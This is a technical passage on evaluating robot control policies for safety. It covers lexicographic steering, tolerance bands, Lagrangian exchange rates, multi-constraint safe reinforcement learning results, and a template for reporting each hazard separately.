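The newest application leaves the trained policy unchanged. Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, tested it on a simulated delivery robot that should avoid steps it cannot climb and, as a lower priority, stay off lawns. At each planning step, the policy proposes 16 paths. A program then nudges each path away from lawns, in the direction

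$$d = \nabla f + \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(\frac{\phi - \langle \nabla f, \nabla g \rangle}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2},\ 0\right).$$

The path moves a small distance in the direction $-d$. Here $f$ is the lawn cost, $g$ is the cost of terrain the robot may be unable to cross, and $\phi$ is the required decrease in $g$. If reducing the lawn cost already lowers $g$ enough, $\lambda$ is zero. Otherwise, $\lambda$ is just large enough to produce the required decrease. $\lambda$ can therefore change as the path moves, unlike the multiplier in a weighted sum, which is the same everywhere.

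The program then keeps the paths whose terrain cost is within a tolerance of the lowest, and from these it keeps the ones with nearly the lowest lawn cost. It breaks any remaining ties using progress towards the goal and the policy's estimate of quality.

Jia and How ran 60 deliveries three times with each method. The table gives averages, with distances per delivery.

| Method | Successful deliveries out of 60 | Distance on lawn | Failures at a high step | Distance driven |
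|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 44.3 | 9.24 m | 12.0 | 27.2 m |
| Selection by priority only | 48.0 | 7.01 m | 9.0 | 27.2 m |
| Weighted sum, three tuned settings | 49.7 to 51.0 | 6.34 to 6.84 m | 5.7 to 8.3 | 27.4 to 27.7 m |
| Steering and selection by priority | 56.0 | 2.60 m | 2.0 | 36.9 m |

The full method did better on both costs, though the robot drove over 9 metres further per delivery. Jia and How explain that a weight that preserves the priority on one route may fail on another, because long routes can build up much more lawn cost than short ones. They chose the routes to make the two costs conflict, and 55 of the 60 direct lines crossed a lawn, so the advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary routes. In three failures, the steering led the robot into a spot where it couldn't climb back onto the pavement.

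On the LIBERO tabletop tasks, where costs vary less between attempts, a tuned weighted sum did as well as the priority method. In a small three-level example, a wall weight of 30 kept the robot out of the walls when the lawn weight was 3. When the lawn weight was 10, the robot entered a wall by more than a centimetre in 189 of 200 episodes. Weights can therefore preserve a priority, but someone has to find values that work and recheck them when the costs change.

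### Small differences and tolerance bands

Jia and How's program compares the computed costs of paths before the robot takes one, but an evaluator ranking finished policies has only noisy counts. Policy A ranks above policy B because it had two fewer collision steps, a difference of a tenth of a second. Under a strict priority order, A would still rank higher even if it spent nearly all of its 20,000 control steps, almost 17 minutes, inside the keep-out zone.

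The lead may also be due to chance. If two policies had the same collision rate and six independent collision steps occurred between them, the split would be 4 to 2 or more uneven about 69% of the time. The difference between A's 2 steps and C's 20 is much less likely to be chance, unless all 20 came from one long contact. Counting separate contacts instead of steps would help the evaluator check this.

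One remedy is a tolerance band, which treats small differences as ties. With a band of 2, A and B tie on collisions, and A wins because it has fewer zone steps. But these ties are not transitive. Counts of 2 and 4 tie, as do 4 and 6, yet 2 beats 6. With three more constructed policies, this produces a cycle in the ranking.

| Policy (constructed) | Collision steps | Zone steps |
|---|---|---|
| E | 2 | 300 |
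| F | 4 | 200 |
| G | 6 | 100 |

E and F tie on collisions, and F beats E on zone steps. G beats F in the same way. But E beats G on collisions, so none of the three beats both of the others.

Jia and How avoid the cycle by measuring the tolerance from the best candidate. E has the fewest collision steps and F is within the tolerance, so G is eliminated and F wins on zone steps. If someone withdraws E, the lowest count becomes 4. G is then within the tolerance and beats F, although neither policy has changed. This matters little for a robot that chooses one path and then replans, but on a public leaderboard a new entry could reverse the order of two old ones.

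Fixed bands avoid both problems. If 0 to 4 collision steps form one band and 5 to 9 the next, the order of any two policies depends only on their own counts. However, 4 and 5 then fall in different bands, while 0 and 4 count as equal. The evaluator should set the boundaries before testing, because a boundary chosen afterwards can decide the winner.

### Ranking events instead of hazard names

A priority order can also fail because its categories are too broad. A rule that puts all collisions first ranks a light touch on a cardboard box as worse than a fast movement beside someone's head, if the movement counts only as a zone entry. The evaluator should rank events by what happened and who was exposed.

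Suppose that every collision in the constructed comparison was a light touch on a box, and that a person was present during 12 of A's zone steps, 3 of C's and none of B's.

| Event, gravest first (constructed) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact that could injure a person | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zone steps with a person present | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Light contact with an object | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Zone steps with nobody present | 28 | 300 | 57 |
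| Joint-limit steps | 600 | 60 | 20 |

The order is now B, C, A. The robots did the same things as before, but A has gone from first to last.

The lower rows probably shouldn't have strict priority over one another, since few people would accept any number of joint overshoots to avoid one light touch on a box. Chang describes a form of trumping that applies only above a threshold. An evaluator could apply this by giving the first two rows strict priority and combining the other three in a weighted sum. People who reject weights for injuries may still accept them for damage to boxes and gearboxes.

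This ranking requires recordings that show whether a person was present and what the robot hit. Simulated scenes without people, such as those in *SafeVLA-Bench*, could not provide data for the first two rows.

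## Reporting each hazard separately

An evaluator who accepts neither weights nor a strict order of priority can still publish a vector report, which gives a separate figure for each hazard. Readers can use these figures to calculate a weighted total or a priority ranking, but they could not recover the separate figures from a total alone.

Without choosing weights, a reader can check whether one policy dominates another and whether each policy stays within a separate limit for each hazard.

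Dominance is most useful for comparing versions of the same policy. Suppose the constructed policy C has 20 joint-limit steps, 60 zone steps and 20 collision steps per 100 rollouts, and an engineer retrains it and reduces these to 18, 55 and 20. The new version is safer under any positive weights. If it had 21 collision steps, the engineer would have to decide whether avoiding seven lesser violation steps justifies one more collision step.

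Someone has to choose the limits, but each limit is in the hazard's own unit, so a technician can set the joint limit and a safety officer the collision limit. The evaluator should also allow for chance. B's 4 collision steps are within a limit of 5, but even if those steps were independent, a 95% interval for the long-run count would be about 1 to 10.

### How limits produce an exchange rate

Engineers can also keep hazards separate during training. The constrained problem from the first section has a limit $d_i$ for each expected cost $J_i$, and the usual method attaches a multiplier $\lambda_i$ to each cost. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this method as

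$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \Big[ J_r(\pi) - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i \big(J_i(\pi) - d_i\big) \Big]$$

The expression in brackets is the Lagrangian. The training program improves the policy $\pi$ for the current multipliers, then adjusts each multiplier by

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_i + \eta\,(J_i(\pi) - d_i)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. A multiplier rises while its cost is above the limit and falls while its cost is below.

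At any moment, one extra collision step lowers the Lagrangian by $\lambda_c$ and one extra zone step lowers it by $\lambda_z$. One collision step therefore counts as much as $\lambda_c / \lambda_z$ zone steps, a ratio that nobody chose directly.

An example shows where the rate comes from. Suppose the best reward a policy can earn with $z$ zone steps and $c$ collision steps is $20\sqrt{z} + 20\sqrt{c}$, because taking shortcuts saves time. At the solution, each multiplier equals the reward the policy would gain per additional step allowed if the engineer loosened that limit slightly, which is $10/\sqrt{z}$ for the zone and $10/\sqrt{c}$ for collisions.

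| Limits (constructed) | Zone and collision steps used | $\lambda_z$ | $\lambda_c$ | Zone steps per collision step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone 100, collisions 4 | 100 and 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Zone 100, collisions 1 | 100 and 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Zone 25, collisions 4 | 25 and 4 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Sum of both 104 | 52 and 52 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1 |

Changing either limit changes the rate. With a single limit on the sum, the rate is 1 whatever the limit is, and the policy uses 52 collision steps instead of 4. If the engineer weighted collisions by 45 in the sum, the rate would be fixed at 45 before training began.

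The rate from separate limits also depends on the task, so it does not measure severity. If collisions saved less time and the second term were $2\sqrt{c}$, the limits of 100 and 4 would give a rate of 0.5. A collision step would then count half as much as a zone step, although the collision limit is 25 times as strict.

Reading the rate from a training log takes some care. Spoor and colleagues rescale the cost's influence on each update so that a multiplier of 1 balances cost against reward. The effective penalty is then the multiplier times the scaling factor, so a comparison of two hazards must include the factor for each. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), which trains several agents under shared constraints, also uses one multiplier per limit, but one of its baselines resets the multipliers each time it switches to another agent.

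Some newer methods let the multiplier vary with the situation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a single multiplier pools the risk over all situations and cannot guarantee safety in any particular one. A neural network can supply a different multiplier for each situation, but this makes training unstable, which the paper tries to fix. With such a network for each hazard, the exchange rate could also change from moment to moment.

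### How well training with several constraints works

Meeting even one limit is difficult. Spoor and colleagues trained policies on eight simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, first with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, then with two methods that adjust the multiplier automatically. The best multiplier depended on both the task and the limit. In a task where the robot follows a circle, tightening the limit below about 20 greatly reduced reward, while loosening it above 20 increased reward only a little. Neither automatic method was consistently better. In a task where the robot must reach a goal with a cost limit of 25, both exceeded the limit on average (25.5 and 30.8), as did the best fixed multiplier (25.5).

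Adding constraints creates further problems. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls two constraints redundant if they push the policy in almost the same direction during an update, and conflicting if they push it in nearly opposite directions. A speed limit and a rule against leaving the track are likely to be redundant, because a fast robot also tends to run off the track. A maximum and a minimum speed are likely to conflict.

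Their method goes through the constraints in random order and keeps each one only if it neither duplicates nor opposes those already kept. It then randomly chooses one of the constraints it kept and applies it, reducing its effect on the update if others were dropped. They compared this with the ordinary method, which applies every constraint at each update. The table gives averages over four training algorithms. The cost shown is the worst constraint's cost divided by its limit, so a value above 1 is a violation.

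| Simulated task | Ordinary method: reward | Ordinary method: worst cost | Gradient shaping: reward | Gradient shaping: worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, two constraints likely to be redundant | 230 | 0.84 | 367 | 0.92 |
| Car, with a conflicting third constraint | 22 | 2.94 | 197 | 0.72 |

The ordinary method kept the drone safe but made it overcautious, and the car got stuck in poor and unsafe behaviour. These results are a practical reason not to add every conceivable hazard as a constraint. They do not show that redundant hazards should share a column in a report, since an extra column cannot make the robot overcautious.

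Because these results include only the worst constraint, a reader can't tell which limit the car broke. A car with normalised costs of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 would also get the same score as one with 0.9 on all three.

Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, report each hazard in its own column. Their method reduces the influence of the task reward as the predicted risk rises, so that getting out of danger takes priority. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot that had to avoid obstacles without collapsing. The method builds on Recovery RL, in which a second policy takes over when the risk gets too high.

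| Method | Task reward | Collisions | Collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalties | 1,134 | 69.7 | 0.39 |
| Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.5 | 0.42 |
| Objective suppression, first setting | 1,215 | 4.4 | 0.43 |
| Objective suppression, second setting | 1,176 | 2.9 | 0.54 |

Each row has fewer collisions than the one above it but more collapses, so no method is better than another on both hazards. The second setting of objective suppression beats the first only if a collapse is less than about 13 times as bad as a collision. The differences in collapses are small compared with the variation between training runs, so that figure is very rough.

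Zhou and colleagues searched for penalty weights that would cut collisions without losing too much reward and found none. In Recovery RL, the second policy ignored obstacles when collapsing had a high weight and tended to collapse in front of them when it had a low one. Objective suppression eased this conflict, but its formula still has a weight for each risk.

In a driving simulator, the new method was safer than Recovery RL on both measures, with 0.08 collisions against 0.24 and an out-of-lane figure of 13 against 33. Its task reward was a third lower (83 against 125), which the paper calls a small decrease. On the company's own driving data, the collision rate improved by 2% and harsh braking by 38%. Averaging those two improvements would give 20%, which is far from both.

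### A policy that no weights select

A weighted sum can also exclude a policy that some people would have good reason to choose. The table gives hypothetical costs for three more policies whose costs do not vary between rollouts.

| Policy (constructed) | Zone cost | Collision cost | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0 | 10 | $10w_c$ |
| K | 10 | 0 | $10w_z$ |
| M | 6 | 6 | $6w_z + 6w_c$ |

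None of the three dominates another. But M never has the lowest total, because for any non-negative weights that are not both zero,

$$\min(10w_c,\ 10w_z)\ \le\ 5(w_z + w_c)\ <\ 6(w_z + w_c).$$

The average of H's and K's totals is always below M's total, so at least one of H and K always has a lower total than M. Policy B from the main comparison is different because it comes first for some weights.

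A site manager who allows at most 7 of each cost would have to choose M, because H and K each break a limit. M is also the best choice if harm grows faster than the count. For example, with squared costs and equal weights, the totals are 100 for H, 100 for K and 72 for M.

If only averages matter, M is not needed. A company could run H in half of its rollouts and K in the other half, for averages of 5 and 5, which dominate M. Spoor and colleagues cite a proof that the multiplier method can in principle solve the constrained problem exactly, and that problem limits only expected costs.

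But if the limit of 7 applies to each rollout, the mixture breaks it every time. The mixture may also be unfair. If the company sends H to one site and K to another, the people at the first site get all the collisions.

### What published reports include

Some robotics research already reports safety figures separately. *ROBEL* (Ahn, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a low-cost robot hand and a four-legged robot for learning experiments, and defined separate counts for joints near their position limits, joints moving too fast and motors drawing too much current. It considered a benchmark task solved only if every count was zero. With two training methods, the hand learned to turn an object but still had significant violations.

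Even a count this simple needs a careful definition. For a robot with $N$ joints, the position count at one moment is

$$s_{\text{position}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( \mathbf{1}\big(|\theta_i - \beta_{i,\text{lower}}| < \epsilon\big) + \mathbf{1}\big(|\theta_i - \beta_{i,\text{upper}}| < \epsilon\big) \Big),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the joint's position, the two $\beta$ values are its bounds, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A joint within $\epsilon$ of a bound adds 1. Taken literally, the formula adds nothing for a joint that has gone more than $\epsilon$ past the bound, which is worse.

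Ahn and colleagues also recorded 29 broken motors over about 14,000 hours of training at two sites, or roughly one every 480 hours. They did not compare the breakages with the violation counts, though doing so could have helped show which kind of violation wears out motors and provided some of the evidence for a severity weight.

Jabbour and colleagues defined five safety measures for robot arms in their study of pruning, which shrinks a model by removing some of its weights. Two are the rules on joint limits and the gripper's workspace described earlier. The other three flag a collision by any part of the arm except the gripper, an object moving faster than 1 metre per second, and a robot with more than 1% of its body outside its allowed region. They report only the share of rollouts in which the robot broke at least one rule.

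Pruning badly damaged the policies. OpenVLA's average success over four sets of tabletop tasks fell from 76% to under 4%, and its share of unsafe rollouts rose by 13.6 percentage points. Adding back a compressed version of what pruning had removed raised OpenVLA's success to 51%. With this repair, the share of unsafe rollouts was only 1.5 points above the unpruned level, although that figure probably also includes a second model, WorldVLA.

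The missing breakdown matters because Jabbour and colleagues derived the allowed regions from a reference dataset. A pruned robot therefore counts as unsafe whether it strikes the table or waves its arm in empty space outside the usual area. Either kind of violation could account for most of the 13.6-point increase, and the repair may have fixed one kind more than the other.

Jabbour and colleagues also tested a real humanoid robot that had to put an apple in a bin. The pruned policy was unsafe in nine of ten trials. They describe the robot hitting itself, hitting the table, and moving its hands past the table's edges, but they do not say how many trials had each.

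Some benchmarks for VLAs now publish more. SafeVLA-Bench gives a violation rate for each rule, and SafeVLA breaks its total into five categories.

### Objections to separate figures

Critics may object that separate figures leave too many policies unranked. If $k$ hazards are independent and there are no ties, the chance that one of two policies is safer on every hazard is $2^{1-k}$, or 1 in 4 for three hazards and 1 in 128 for eight. Hazards are usually somewhat positively correlated, so the real chance is often higher, but a report covering many hazards will still leave many pairs unranked.

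People who only partly agree about weights can still settle many of these pairs. If everyone accepts that a joint-limit step and a zone step are equally bad, and that a collision step is at least 35 times as bad as either, then C ranks last among A, B and C, and the group can drop it. The evaluator can also merge hazards that lead to the same loss, such as two ways of scratching the same table. If reasonable people still disagree about a pair after that, ranking the two would only hide the disagreement.

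Splitting violations into more columns leaves fewer events in each, so the rates of rare hazards are hard to estimate. A policy with no collisions in 100 independent rollouts could still have a true collision rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence, and showing that the rate is lower would take many more rollouts.

Adding the columns doesn't provide the missing data, however. A's total of 642 consists almost entirely of joint-limit steps, so it looks precise but gives very little information about how often A collides. The evaluator can put an interval beside each figure, record near misses, and run extra rollouts in the situations most likely to cause a collision. The report should list those extra rollouts on their own line because they don't represent normal use.

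Some readers will still add up the columns, which counts a collision step the same as a joint-limit step. An evaluator can't prevent this, but can print a total with its weights and show the weights at which the ranking changes. Readers who want a single number can then see the assumptions behind it.

A vector report also leaves the choice of robot to the manager, who can first remove any policy that breaks a limit or is dominated, then apply weights or priorities that suit the site. The limits used earlier would remove A, B and C, so the manager would have to loosen a limit, ask for a better policy or buy nothing. This takes more work than picking the top robot on a leaderboard, but buyers for a storeroom and a family kitchen can use the same report to reach different decisions. The manager should write down the reason for the choice so that people who work near the robot can challenge it.

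### A report on policies A, B and C

The template below shows what a full report on the three constructed policies would contain. It treats the results of the 100 rollouts as sample estimates rather than exact long-run rates. "Missing" marks measurements that the original table omits. Where the other figures narrow down a missing number, its possible range follows in brackets.

| Entry (constructed) | A | B | C |
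|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-limit steps | 600 | 60 | 20 |
| Keep-out-zone steps | 40 | 300 | 60 |
| Collision steps | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Rollouts with a joint-limit violation | Missing (18 to 60) | Missing (1 to 25) | Missing (1 to 20) |
| Rollouts with a zone entry | Missing (1 to 40) | Missing (1 to 25) | Missing (1 to 30) |
| Rollouts with a collision | Missing (1 to 2) | Missing (1 to 4) | Missing (1 to 20) |
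| Rollouts with any violation (95% interval) | 60 (50 to 69) | 25 (18 to 34) | 30 (22 to 40) |
| Typical and worst joint overshoot, in radians | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Typical and worst zone penetration, in metres | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Typical and worst contact force, in newtons | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 95% intervals for the step counts | Missing | Missing | Missing |
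| What the robot hit, and whether anyone was in the zone | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Task success | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Limit exceeded (joint 100, zone 100, collision 5) | Joint | Zone | Collision |
| Total with weights of 1 (joint), 1 (zone) and 45 (collision) | 730 | 540 | 980 |
| Collision weights that give the lowest total, other weights at 1 | Above 140 | 17.5 to 140 | Below 17.5 |

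Earlier examples assumed some of the missing values, such as a depth of 5 centimetres for every zone step. Those were assumptions for a single calculation, so they do not belong in the report.

The step counts have no intervals because violating steps come in runs, and a formula that treated B's 300 zone steps as independent events would give an interval that is too narrow. An evaluator who has the recordings can repeatedly draw whole rollouts at random with replacement, recalculate each count for every draw, and report the spread.

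The last row also depends on giving joint-limit and zone steps equal weight, so a full report would include rows for other ratios of the two weights.

For these three policies, the evaluator should fill in the collision entries first. C's 20 collision steps may all come from one rollout in which the gripper leaned on a cupboard for a second. In that case, C collided in no more rollouts than A or B. If the 20 steps were separate impacts in different rollouts, C hit something in one rollout out of five.
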